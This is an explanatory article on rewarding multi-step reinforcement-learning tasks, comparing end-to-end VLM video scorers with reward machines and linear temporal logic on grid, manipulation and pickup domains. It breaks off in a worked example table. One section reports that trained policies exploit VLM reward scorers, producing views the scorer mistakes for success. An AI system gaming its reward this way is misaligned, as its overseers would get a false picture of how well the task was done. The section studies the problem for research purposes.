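# Reward machines and temporal logic combined with learned visual detectors as rewards for reinforcement learning

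## Why multi-step tasks defeat rewards computed from single images

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a character in a simulated world, learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action, the surroundings change, and a number called the reward comes back. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy: formally, a probability for each possible action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If r_t is the reward at step t, the quantity to maximise is

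r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

where γ, the discount, is usually a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 today.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* that agents do not perceive reward in the world around them, so a person has to program it. In a simulator this can be easy, because a program can read the exact position of every object and give a reward of 1 when the drawer is open. A robot in a kitchen observes only a camera image, so the reward program has to determine from pixels whether the drawer is open. Vision-language models (VLMs) have made that step much easier. They learn from images and text together, and can compare an image with a description or answer a question about it without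 anybody writing code for drawers.

Rewards computed from images matter in both of the usual training regimes, online and offline reinforcement learning. In online learning, the agent improves as it acts, so it needs a reward at every step, often for millions of steps. In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes without acting. If the recordings contain images and actions but no rewards, the rewards can be computed afterwards, so one set of recordings can serve many tasks. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) recorded 1,000 episodes on a small grid and used them to train agents for four different instructions, computing a new set of rewards for each.

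### Two histories, one picture

In one example, an agent moves on an eight-by-eight grid seen from above. A few cells contain coloured shapes, and an orange highlight marks the agent's cell. The instruction is to visit the red triangle, then the green one, then the blue one. The agent follows this order in one episode and walks straight to the blue triangle in another. The final images are identical, pixel for pixel, because the shapes stay in place after a visit and the orange highlight is behind the blue triangle both times.

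Let o be the image both agents produce on reaching blue, and let R be any function that turns an image into a reward. Both agents receive the same reward, R(o). If it is high, it also rewards the agent that skipped most of the task, and if it is low, the agent that did everything right gets nothing for finishing. This holds whether R is a line of code or the best VLM in existence, because its input is identical in the two cases. Letting the reward also depend on the last move does not help, because both agents can step onto blue from the same neighbouring cell. Giving R the last three frames does not help either if the visit to red happened twenty steps ago.

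The agent maximises total reward, which barely depends on the order in which the images appear. Letting R reward red and green along the way, and not only blue at the end, therefore does little to enforce the order. A round trip that passes red, green and blue and returns to its starting cell contains the same images, the same number of times, as that trip walked backwards. Without discounting, the two trips have equal total reward for every possible R, although only the first follows the instruction.

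Discounting breaks the tie because earlier rewards count for more, but making red worth more than green and green worth more than blue doesn't solve the problem, because R rewards the agent again on every return. Suppose R gives 1 for each image in which the agent stands on one of the three triangles. An agent that follows the instruction and stops collects at most 3. An agent that finds red and then repeatedly steps off and back on collects 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … from its first arrival, which comes to 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50 at γ = 0.99. If the reward for blue is raised a hundredfold, the agent heads straight for blue, unless red happens to lie on the way. The instruction requires a reward for red only the first time and for blue only after green, and neither condition is a property of any single image.

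A reward of this sort depends on the history of the environment, not just its current state. Such rewards are called non-Markovian because they lack the Markov property, by which the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Whatever keeps track of the history has to inform the policy as well as the reward. An agent halfway between red and green should walk towards red if it has not been there yet and towards green if it has, but a policy that receives only the current image has to treat both situations alike. Even with a perfect reward, such an agent could not do the task reliably.

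A reward computed from a single image fails on a multi-step task when the image does not retain what the agent has done, or when the order matters and the result looks the same either way. It can still work on other multi-step tasks. If the agent must open a drawer and a window in either order, an image of both open is good evidence that it has done both. Parac and Ardon tested the effect of missing history by having a VLM estimate progress on the task of reaching a triangle and then a circle, over 200 episodes in which the agent took an optimal path. The VLM received the frames in random order, so it had to judge progress from the contents of each one. Its estimates scored 0.54 for ranking the frames in their true order, where 1 is perfect. When they altered the environment so that every visited object turned yellow, the score rose to 0.88. The color change made the agent's history visible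 in each frame, which closed most of the gap to a perfect ranking. The experiment covers only one toy task on one grid, and objects in real kitchens do not change color when visited, but it shows the cause clearly.

### Two remedies

End-to-end video scoring computes the reward from the whole episode instead of a single image. A VLM receives the full instruction and the video of the episode, and judges whether the agent has succeeded or how far it has got. The video shows the order of events, but whether the model uses that information properly is an empirical question.

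The other remedy separates judging images from keeping track of the past. A detector, called the labelling function in the literature, determines from each observation which propositions are true. A proposition is a true-or-false statement about the current moment, such as "the agent is on a red object" or "the drawer is open". The detector may be a VLM answering one question per proposition, a small neural network, or a few lines of code attached to a sensor. An explicit automaton, which has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, keeps track of the past. It takes in the detector's outputs one by one and changes state as the task advances. A reward machine is an automaton of this kind that also outputs reward when it changes state.

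Until the grid task is complete, the automaton needs only three states: nothing done, red done, and both red and green done. The reward for standing on blue is 1 in the third state and 0 in the other two. The image and the automaton's state together determine the reward, which the image alone did not, and a policy that receives both can head for the right triangle. Toro Icarte and colleagues state more generally that a reward that depends on history when defined over environment states alone becomes an ordinary reward over pairs of environment and machine states, and that standard learning algorithms apply to these pairs.

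The drawback of using an automaton is that its rewards depend on the detector. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car at an intersection. One can specify how the car should behave precisely in terms of whether a pedestrian is crossing and what colour the light is, but the car has to determine both from cameras and laser sensors with noisy or obstructed views. A video scorer can misjudge an episode too, but a single wrong detection can put an automaton in the wrong state, and every later reward then follows from that mistake.

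### Where the idea comes from

The formal work is much older than the visual work. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed verifying computer programs by reasoning about how events depend on one another in time. Later logics based on this work have operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove applied temporal logic to rewards in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). They observed that people often want to reward behaviour over time rather than a momentary state, so they attached values to temporal formulas and gave an algorithm that turns the resulting problem into an equivalent one with ordinary rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, and their simplest example is an agent that must fetch coffee and then deliver it to an office.

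Camera images came into this research through robotics. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2021) combined reward machines with policies that act on overhead images of a table where a robot arm picks up and places blocks. The work did not address the full problem, because its detectors were hard-coded in a simulator and its method assumed that the current state shows what remains to be done. Adding the machine's state to the policy's input still helped, even where the image already contained that information. On long tasks, the agent needed a sixth of the training steps that a standard agent did. An explicit record of progress can therefore help even when different stages look different, because the network no longer has to infer the stage from a handful of pixels.

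### Three test domains

Parac and Ardon compared the two remedies in three simulated domains, without a real camera. The domains differ in how much an image shows of what happened earlier.

GeoGrid is the grid from the example above. It holds six objects, a triangle and a circle in each of red, green and blue, arranged in one of ten fixed layouts. The agent starts in a random empty cell and moves up, down, left or right. Five propositions describe what it is standing on: a red, green or blue object, a circle, a triangle. Two of them hold at once when it reaches an object, so on the red triangle both "red" and "triangle" are true. There are four instructions:

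- **Sequence:** "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle."
- **Loop:** "Repeatedly go to a red triangle", then to the green and the blue one, in the same order on every lap.
- **Logic:** "Go to all six objects", with the condition "always go to red objects before blue objects, and blue objects before green objects".
- **Safety:** "Go to a red object, then a blue object, then a green object", with the addition "but always avoid triangles".

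The example above was the Sequence task. In Loop, the same image recurs on every lap, but a visit to red should count only when a new lap is due. Logic lets the agent reach either red object first, but only 8 of the 720 orders in which it could first reach six objects satisfy the condition. Safety adds a rule against stepping on triangles. A reward function that looks at one image can penalize the agent while it stands on a triangle, because the violation is visible then. It cannot withhold the final reward from an agent that crossed a triangle thirty steps earlier and now stands on the green circle, because the image would look the same if the agent had never touched a triangle.

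OGBench-Scene is a robotic manipulation domain with a drawer, a window, two buttons that lock and unlock them, and a red cube. The robot arm moves continuously rather than from cell to cell. The propositions are that the drawer is unlocked, the window is unlocked, the drawer is open, the window is fully open, and the cube is inside the drawer. The four tasks are to open the drawer and the window, to close both and then lock them again, to put the cube into the drawer, and to put the cube into the drawer and also open the window. The image shows most of this directly. For example, a locked drawer has a red handle, and if the cube is not visible, it must be in the drawer. Memory is therefore less of a difficulty here than in GeoGrid. The hard parts are reading the image correctly (a partly open window does not count as open) and controlling the arm over long stretches.

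MiniWorld-Pickup puts the agent in a walled room with three balls and three boxes, again in red, green and blue. The agent sees only what is in front of it. It can turn, move forwards or backwards, and pick up an object directly ahead, which then vanishes from the room. The propositions describe events, so "a red object was just picked up" is true at the step of the pickup and false at the next. The four tasks are to pick up the red, green and blue boxes in that order; to collect all six objects under the same colour rule as in Logic; to pick up the red, blue and green balls in that order without taking a box; and to take a ball, then a box, then another ball. An object missing from the view may have been picked up or may be behind the agent. Even an image of the whole room would show only which objects the agent had taken, not the order in which it took them.

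## How end-to-end video scoring works and what it captures of order

How a scorer processes a video's frames determines whether its reward reflects the order of events. Some designs discard that order before the model computes anything, and others learn from labels that barely depend on it.

### Comparing images with a sentence

The simplest design measures how well an image matches the instruction. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), or VLM-RM for short, does this with CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and texts. CLIP converts an image into a vector, called an embedding, and a text into another vector of the same length. Its training placed matching pairs close together. The reward for an observation o under an instruction g is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

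r(o) = φ(o) · ψ(g) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖ψ(g)‖)

Here φ(o) is the embedding of the image and ψ(g) is the embedding of the text. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Any picture of a robot resembles any sentence about robots to some degree, so the method also uses a second, generic text as a baseline. VLM-RM uses this baseline to project irrelevant dimensions out of the goal embedding, as *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) summarises it. A simulated humanoid learned most of the tasks tried from these rewards, with short prompts describing the tasks. Larger CLIP models gave significantly better rewards.

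VLM-RM scores one image at a time, so everything in the previous section about single images applies to it. *RoboCLIP* (2023) instead embeds the video of the whole episode using S3D, a model pretrained on videos of people doing everyday tasks, and compares the result with the embedding of a text or a demonstration video. The similarity is the reward at the last step, and the reward is zero at all earlier steps. The order of events can affect this reward, but only to the extent that the single vector representing the episode preserves it.

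Neither formula has a separate operation for "then" or "not". The instruction "Go to a red object but avoid triangles" becomes a single vector, and only the training data determine whether pictures of triangles lie near it or far from it.

### Asking whether the task succeeded

Alternatively, one can give a VLM the instruction and the video and ask whether the agent succeeded. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if the VLM answers yes, and 0 otherwise. Because the VLM receives the full instruction and the frames in order, it could in principle judge correctly whether the agent followed an instruction such as "red, then green, then blue".

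Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, tested such verdicts on six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. For each task, they recorded 1,000 episodes with a policy that succeeded about half the time and gave the full videos to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model identified 73% of the successes, but its precision, the share of episodes it called successful that really were, was only 33%. Asking it to reason in writing first raised precision to 44%. Ma and colleagues attribute the low precision to a bias towards answering "failure", which seems backwards because false successes lower precision. They also report that policies trained on the accepted episodes suffered from the many failures among them. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and later models may well do better.

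Learned success-or-failure rewards are also a weaker training signal than learned progress rewards. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to predict three kinds of reward from videos of three simulated manipulation tasks: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, and progress in five levels. Both kinds of progress reward trained policies nearly as fast as the simulator's true reward did. The learned success-or-failure reward did significantly worse.

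### Progress from shuffled frames

Ma and colleagues propose Generative Value Learning (GVL), which estimates progress for every frame. They designed it to address a failure in which a VLM, asked to estimate task completion at each frame of a video shown in order, tends to return steadily rising percentages regardless of the instruction or the quality of the attempt. They hypothesize that VLMs learned from videos in chronological order and picked up the order itself as a cue.

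GVL removes the cue. It reduces the video to 30 frames, shuffles them, and prompts the VLM for a whole number from 0 to 100 for each frame:

v_σ(1), …, v_σ(T) = VLM(o_σ(1), …, o_σ(T); instruction, o_1)

where σ is a random permutation. The first frame, o_1, appears separately, in its true role. Without this anchor the direction of time would be ambiguous, because a video of a drawer opening, played backwards, is a perfectly good video of a drawer closing. The VLM produces its estimates one after another, with the earlier ones still in its context, which keeps them consistent. When Ma and colleagues had the VLM rate each frame in isolation, the estimates on one robot dataset bore no relation to the true order.

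Shuffling forces the model to look at the contents of the frames, but it removes order information that ordered tasks need. The round trip past red, green and blue from the previous section and the same trip walked backwards contain the same frames and begin with the same one. GVL therefore gives the VLM the same input in both cases, up to the random shuffle, so the VLM cannot systematically assign a frame a higher value in one trip than in the other. The order is used only afterwards, to put the values into their true sequence and check whether they rise.

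### Value-order correlation and what it misses

That check has a name. Value-order correlation (VOC) is the rank correlation between the predicted progress values and the true order of the frames. If d_i is the difference between the rank of frame i's value and its position in time, and no two values are equal, then

VOC = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (T(T² − 1))

Suppose a scorer gives five successive frames the values 0, 20, 60, 40 and 100. The third and fourth values are swapped, so Σ d_i² = 2 and the VOC is 0.9. VOC ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. The 0.54 that Parac and Ardon measured for "triangle, then circle" was a VOC.

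VOC is based on the assumption that progress rises steadily in an expert's video, so a good scorer should have a high VOC on such videos. But a high VOC doesn't show that a scorer is good. A scorer that ignores the images and outputs the frame number has a VOC of 1 on every video, including failures and videos unrelated to the instruction. Ma and colleagues observed something close to this when they turned shuffling off, as the scores for failed episodes were distributed much like those for successful ones. With shuffling, classifying episodes with a VOC above 0.5 as successes was 71% accurate. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised accuracy to 75% and precision to 85%.

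VOC also ignores the size of the values, so a scorer whose values rise steadily from only 1% to 30% over a completed task gets a perfect score. It suits only tasks whose frames have one natural order. Ma and colleagues name wiping and stirring as tasks where it fails, and repeatedly visiting three triangles would be another.

*VITA* (Ziakas and Russo, 2025) shows that a scorer with a much higher VOC is not necessarily better at spotting bad attempts. One of its scorers, CLIP-GRU, passes CLIP embeddings through a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from frame to frame. On expert videos of pick-and-place tasks, its VOC was 0.77, against 0.27 for GVL. The paper also tests five sets of recordings made by a heavily randomised controller, on which a good scorer should produce lower VOCs than on the expert videos. GVL did so for all five sets and CLIP-GRU for four. CLIP-GRU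 was trained to predict each frame's position in an expert video, so its high VOC partly measures how well it learned to do that.

### Models trained on robot videos

More recent work trains VLMs specifically to score robot videos. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on those alone learns little about when to give a low score. Lee and colleagues create examples of failure from successful videos in two ways. They change the instruction paired with a video, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a partial success for placing the pepper on a shelf and a failure for cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short to make incomplete attempts. A VLM then filters out the examples whose scores do not fit.

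The resulting model, RoboReward, takes an instruction and the video of an episode and outputs a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee and colleagues trained it on about 45,000 scored episodes and compared 22 models on 2,831 others, whose scores people had verified. The version with eight billion parameters was off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.851 for Gemini 3 Pro. Training without the manufactured failures raised the average error of the smaller, four-billion-parameter version from 0.845 to 1.450. Accuracy also varied widely with the robot and the scene. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one group of recordings to 1.37 on another.

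Lee and colleagues also used the scores to improve an existing policy on a real robot arm. Its success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, the rates reached 75% and 90%. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the gap on the drawer task is only two trials.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, set a harder test, in which the policy starts with random actions and the scorer is its only source of reward. Their model produces an estimate during the episode rather than at the end. At step t its input is

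x_t = [g, o_0, o_(t−K+1), …, o_t, p_(t−1)]

which is the instruction g, the first frame, the K most recent frames and the model's own previous progress estimate. It first writes out what has changed and what remains to be done, then outputs a new estimate p_t between −100 and 100. The reward is this number, clipped and rescaled. Schroeder and colleagues trained the model in two stages, first to imitate written reasoning and then, by reinforcement learning, to make the number itself accurate.

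Across 40 simulated and real tasks, policies trained on SOLE-R1's rewards reached at least 50% success on 24, compared with 7 when GPT-5 was the scorer and 5 when Gemini was. RoboReward and the other specialised scorers were close to zero outside one of the simulators. The comparison is not quite fair to RoboReward, because a single score at the end of an episode gives a policy that acts at random very little to learn from, and Lee and colleagues had started from a policy that could already handle objects. All these numbers come from SOLE-R1's developers, and the real-robot results rest on a single training run per task.

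### Order, repetition and prohibitions

RoboReward's scoring rules suggest that these scorers would have trouble with "A, then B" even if they were more accurate. Every score level describes the final state. A 5, for example, means "The final state satisfies all the requirements". The two agents on the grid that end on the blue triangle have identical final states, so a model that applied these rules perfectly would give them the same score, even though it had the whole video as input. Lee and colleagues claim good performance only for short tasks and leave longer ones with several stages to future work.

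SOLE-R1 keeps only a limited record of the past. Anything older than its K recent frames can influence the new progress estimate only through the first frame and the previous estimate. A single number might be enough for a fixed sequence, where one third complete can mean that red is done and green comes next. If the task is to collect six objects in any order, "half done" could stand for any of 20 sets of three, and the model cannot work out from the number which objects remain. The training labels cause another problem. To create examples of lost progress from real footage, Schroeder and colleagues reverse parts of successful videos and let the reversed frames keep their earlier, lower progress values. This teaches the model that retracing a movement undoes its progress, which is true of a drawer that slides shut again but not of the grid, where the visit to red still counts after the agent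 steps back off. Most of their 40 tasks are single actions such as "Close the drawer" or "Press the button", so the success rates are weak evidence of how well SOLE-R1 tracks order.

Parac and Ardon offer more direct evidence on GVL. On "triangle, then circle", they also tried an alternative to the yellow markers. They left the images unchanged, used the VLM to detect when the agent reached the triangle, and ran GVL separately on the parts before and after that point. The VOC rose to 0.99, higher than with the markers. The model could evidently judge progress towards one object very well but lacked the information about which object was due. A logical word in the prompt did not cause trouble by itself. On "reach a red object OR a triangle", a single prompt scored 0.93, and two separate queries combined afterwards scored 0.94. "Or" is an easy case, though, because either object will do at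 any time, so the scoring doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

A completion percentage means little for an instruction to keep circling three triangles forever. To count laps in a video, a model has to distinguish the second visit to red from the first, which is impossible if the frames are shuffled and the two images are identical. For "always avoid triangles", a single step on a triangle anywhere in the video violates the instruction. GVL keeps 30 frames of every video, so if an episode lasts 60 steps and the agent spends one of them on a triangle, evenly spaced frames will miss the violation half the time. A model that receives every frame still has to detect the violation. When Schroeder and colleagues reviewed failed runs by hand, they found that SOLE-R1's most common error was missing a brief contact or change of state, such as a latch releasing.

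The relabelling technique of Lee and colleagues could test whether a score reflects order, counting and prohibitions. To test order, one would keep a video in which the robot opens the drawer and then the window, swap the two in the instruction, and see whether the score falls. One could also swap "twice" and "three times", or add "without touching the cube" to the instruction for a video in which the robot touches it. The average errors and success rates above mix these abilities with object recognition, so a good overall figure is weak evidence for any of them.

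### Policies that exploit the scorer

A scorer's mistakes on recorded videos understate how much its errors can harm training. Reinforcement learning reinforces behavior that raises the reward, so if the scorer mistakes some odd arrangement of gripper and object for success, the policy will tend to find that arrangement and repeat it. An error that is rare in ordinary videos can then occur in nearly every episode.

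Schroeder and colleagues showed this by plotting, for each task, perceived success (the highest progress the scorer reported) and true success according to the simulator. With GPT-5 and the Gemini models as scorers, many failed tasks had high perceived success but true success near zero. The models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper close to an object for a grasp, and the policies learned to produce those views. One of the two cameras is on the robot's wrist, so the policy partly controls which images the scorer receives.

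Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 runs across all the scorers and found that mistakenly detecting success was the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's, against 9% of SOLE-R1's. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few runs per model, but the difference is large. SOLE-R1 mostly failed because its estimates stayed low and flat, so the policy had no rising reward to follow. When the researchers removed simulated failures from SOLE-R1's training data, leaving expert videos and their reversed versions, exploitation increased substantially. Lee and colleagues' model also depended on examples of failure.

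The two teams seem to disagree about how well a test on recorded videos predicts a scorer's usefulness in training. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a scorer's accuracy on held-out episodes and the performance of policies trained with it. Yet GPT-5, which came third of 22 on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, was badly exploited by policies in the experiments of Schroeder and colleagues. The policies' different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. A policy pretrained on demonstrations stays near behaviour that resembles the test videos, while one that starts from random actions reaches situations that no test video contains. Offline reinforcement learning also offers some protection because the agent cannot record new episodes to probe the scorer, although any false successes in the existing recordings still do harm.

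### Adding memory

Ziakas and Russo object to GVL's shuffling because it throws away the temporal order needed to distinguish frames that look alike but belong to different stages. Their own scorer, VITA, processes the frames in sequence and stores the past in its weights. For each frame, CLIP supplies an embedding z_t of the image and the instruction together. A small module with weights θ then takes one step of gradient descent on a reconstruction error ℓ,

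θ_t = θ_(t−1) − η ∇ℓ(z_t; θ_(t−1))

where η is the step size, and the updated module feeds a network that outputs the progress estimate. Because each update starts from the previous weights, θ_t carries traces of every earlier frame. Training tunes the reconstruction task so that these updates improve the progress estimates.

VITA was trained on 2,986 demonstrations by one type of robot in toy kitchens. It had a higher VOC than GVL on all ten test sets, some of which had other robots and tasks (0.49 to 0.82, against 0.16 to 0.37). Resetting the weights at every frame made VITA worse, so the accumulated history contributes. The comparison favours VITA, though, because it was trained to predict a frame's position in time, and VOC measures agreement with that position. Recognising randomised attempts is a better test, and there VITA and GVL both got all five sets right. Ziakas and Russo also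 used VITA's estimates as rewards for offline learning on ten simulated tasks, where policies did slightly better than with the simulator's detailed reward (0.815 against 0.779, with overlapping confidence intervals). All the recordings came from expert policies, so this experiment could hardly show whether VITA scores failures too highly.

*Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) handles memory differently, using a particle filter. At the start of an episode, a VLM splits the instruction into subgoals, such as "the red cube is in the red bowl", and labels each one true or false. It also writes short programs that generate positions where the object would satisfy the subgoal and positions where it would not. From then on, a separate model tracks the objects, and the filter updates the labels. It keeps 100 guesses about which subgoals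 currently hold, favours those that fit the tracked positions, and averages them. The reward comes from changes in that average.

On recordings of a task that sorts cubes by colour, this method identified completed subgoals with 95% accuracy, against 69% when the same VLM judged every step afresh. Much of the gain came from moments when something blocked the view, since the filter does not immediately drop a subgoal when the gripper hides a cube. The filter tracks where the cubes are but not the order in which they got there, so the final list of completed subgoals is the same whichever bowl the robot fills first. The subgoals are close to explicit propositions, because each is a true-or-false statement about the present moment, but the method has no automaton to specify their order.

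### Judging without a list of propositions

The strongest reason to score videos end to end is that nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter. For example, a person can write "fold the dress" and ask for a completion percentage, whereas a list of propositions would have to define when a sleeve is halfway to where it belongs. Graded scores also give credit for near misses. If a robot puts the pepper into the pot instead of onto the shelf, a graded score can reward it for picking up the right object, while a detector that reports only whether the pepper is on the shelf gives it nothing.

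Ma and colleagues used such estimates with a real two-armed robot. They trained policies to imitate human demonstrations, giving more weight to moments when GVL's progress estimate rose. Over ten trials per task, this weighting improved four of seven tasks, including closing a laptop (from 6.5 successes to 9), and made no difference to dress folding. It lowered success on opening a drawer and removing gears, where the camera above the table did not show progress clearly and the VOC was below 0.2.

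Video also shows the speed, smoothness and force of a movement, which are hard to express in a statement about a single moment. A scorer could in principle reward a robot for setting a mug down gently. The specialised models get little training signal for this, because RoboReward's labels are based on the final state and SOLE-R1's on distances between objects or a frame's position in a recording. Under these labels, slamming a drawer shut scores as well as closing it carefully.

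## How reward machines and temporal logic express order, repetition and prohibition

A reward machine can use only the propositions that someone has defined, but it handles order, repetition and prohibition exactly. The same sequence of labels always earns the same rewards, and a person can check the rules on paper before training starts. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such rules as formulas, which software can translate into reward machines.

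### The parts of a reward machine

Parac and Ardon define a reward machine as a tuple

⟨U, P, δ_u, δ_r, u_0, u_A, u_R⟩

with these parts:

- U is a finite set of machine states.
- P is a finite set of propositions. A label is a subset of P and contains the propositions that are true at one step.
- δ_u, the transition function, takes a machine state and a label and returns the next machine state.
- δ_r, the reward function, takes the old and the new machine state and returns a number.
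- u_0 is the initial state, in which every episode begins.
- u_A, the accepting state, records success, and u_R, the rejecting state, records unrecoverable failure. Both are optional, and the episode ends when the machine reaches either.

On a trace L_0, L_1, L_2, … the machine moves from u_i to u_(i+1) = δ_u(u_i, L_i) and pays δ_r(u_i, u_(i+1)).

Listing δ_u in full would take 32 entries per machine state in GeoGrid, one for each subset of the five propositions, so diagrams and code use edges with conditions instead. Let r, g and b mean that the agent is on a red, green or blue object, and c and t that it is on a circle or a triangle. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". An edge with the condition r ∧ t applies to every label that contains both r and t. If no edge applies, the machine stays in its current state and gives zero reward. Two edges from the same state to different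 states must not apply to the same label, because the next state would then be ambiguous.

A reward machine expresses a prohibition as another edge. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) adds fragile decorations to the coffee task, and the agent must not step on them. At each stage of the task, an edge for "decoration" leads to a terminal state and gives no reward. The edge that gives a reward of 1 has the condition "office and not decoration".

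### The operators of linear temporal logic

LTL combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time. In this table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and the trace is L_0, …, L_n.

| In words | In symbols | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | the label L_i contains the proposition p |
| next φ | ○φ | there is a step i + 1, and φ is true there |
| eventually φ | ◇φ | φ is true at step i or at some later step |
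| always φ | □φ | φ is true at step i and at every later step |
| φ until ψ | φ U ψ | ψ is true at step i or later, and φ is true at every step from i until then |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. "Until" requires its second part to become true, so "no blue until red" is false for an agent that never reaches red, even if it never touches blue. The formulas below spell out "until" because U already stands for the set of machine states. LTL originally described infinite traces, but episodes end, so the table gives the version for finite traces.

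### Order and prohibition on the grid

The four GeoGrid tasks come from Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, who built a reward machine for each by hand. For Sequence, nested "eventually" operators fix the order of the three triangles:

◇(r ∧ t ∧ ◇(g ∧ t ∧ ◇(b ∧ t)))

The outer operator requires a visit to the red triangle, the middle one a visit to the green triangle from then on, and the inner one a visit to the blue triangle after that. The machine needs three working states and an accepting state:

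- u_0 → u_1 on r ∧ t
- u_1 → u_2 on g ∧ t
- u_2 → u_A on b ∧ t, with reward 1

Both versions allow detours. An agent that crosses the blue triangle on its way to red still succeeds if it returns to blue at the end. The same wording can require a stricter machine in another environment. In MiniWorld-Pickup, an agent that takes the green box too early cannot put it back, so Parac and Ardon's design rules for that domain add an edge to the rejecting state for every pickup except the one that is due.

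Logic requires visits to all six objects and restricts their order by colour. "Until" expresses the restriction:

(¬b until (r ∧ t)) ∧ (¬b until (r ∧ c)) ∧ (¬g until (b ∧ t)) ∧ (¬g until (b ∧ c)) ∧ ◇(g ∧ t) ∧ ◇(g ∧ c)

The first two parts forbid blue until the agent has visited both red objects, and the next two forbid green until it has visited both blue ones. These four parts also require the agent to visit the red and blue objects, so only the green objects need a separate "eventually".

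The machine for Logic has to record which objects the agent has visited. Six objects have 64 subsets, but only 10 can arise without breaking the colour rule. Four arise while the agent collects red, three more while it collects blue and three more while it collects green. Li and colleagues needed 10 states and 18 transitions. Those numbers fit a design with 12 transitions for progress, four per colour, and 6 that end the episode without reward when the agent reaches a colour too early. In this design, success and failure share one final state and differ only in the reward.

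Safety combines a sequence with a prohibition:

◇(r ∧ ◇(b ∧ ◇g)) ∧ □¬t

Its machine has five states:

- u_0 → u_1 on r ∧ ¬t
- u_1 → u_2 on b ∧ ¬t
- u_2 → u_A on g ∧ ¬t, with reward 1
- u_0, u_1 and u_2 → u_R on t, with reward −1

The first three edges need the condition ¬t because r and t are both true on the red triangle, and without it two edges would apply to the same label. Li and colleagues chose −1 for a violation here and 0 in Logic. A sensible size for such a penalty also depends on how often the detector raises false alarms.

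GeoGrid's propositions are true only while the agent stands on an object, whereas a drawer stays open until something closes it. With lasting conditions, it is easy to write a formula that is too weak. For the instruction "open both the drawer and the window", one might write

◇(drawer open) ∧ ◇(window open)

but an agent can satisfy this by opening the drawer, closing it again and then opening the window. The formula ◇(drawer open ∧ window open) requires both at the same step.

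A reward machine can use backward edges to record that a completed step has been undone. Parac and Ardon split a task involving a drawer and a window into two small machines that run in parallel, one for each object. If the drawer closes again, its machine moves back. Their rules give a reward of 1 for reaching an accepting state and −1 for leaving it, so an agent gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing the drawer.

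### From a formula to a machine

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, showed how to translate reward specifications in LTL and other formal languages into reward machines automatically. One standard way to turn a formula into an automaton is progression. After each label, it rewrites the formula into a condition on the rest of the trace. If φ′ is the result of rewriting φ, the rules are:

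- A proposition becomes "true" if the label contains it and "false" if not.
- ◇φ becomes φ′ ∨ ◇φ.
- □φ becomes φ′ ∧ □φ.
- φ until ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ until ψ)).

When a formula contains "and", "or" or "not", each part progresses separately. Each logically distinct remainder becomes a machine state, and the remainder "false" becomes the rejecting state. There are finitely many states because the rules only recombine pieces of the original formula. When the episode ends, an outstanding "eventually" or "until" counts as false and an outstanding "always" counts as true. "Next" needs extra care at the last step, but none of the four tasks uses it.

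Take the Safety formula and the label {r, c}, which the detector reports on the red circle. The part ◇(r ∧ ◇(b ∧ ◇g)) becomes

◇(b ∧ ◇g) ∨ ◇(r ∧ ◇(b ∧ ◇g))

The second alternative implies the first, since any trace that contains red, blue and green in order also contains blue and then green. The disjunction therefore simplifies to ◇(b ∧ ◇g). This formula no longer requires red, which corresponds to the machine's move from u_0 to u_1.

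The table shows a complete episode of Safety on a layout where the three circles lie close together. The last column gives the formula that remains after each label.

| Step | Agent's cell | Label | Machine state | Reward | Remaining formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | { } | u_0 → u_0 | 0 | ◇(r ∧ ◇(b ∧ ◇g)) ∧ □¬t |
| 1 | green circle | {g, c} | u_0 → u_0 | 0 | unchanged |
| 2 | red circle | {r, c} | u_0 → u_1 | 0 | ◇(b ∧ ◇g) ∧ □¬t |
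| 3 | empty | { } | u_1 → u_1 | 0 | unchanged |
| 4 | red circle | {r, c} | u_1 → u_1 | 0 | unchanged |
| 5 | blue circle | {b, c} | u_1 → u_2 | 0 | ◇g ∧ □¬t |
| 6 | empty | { } | u_2 → u_2 | 0 | unchanged |
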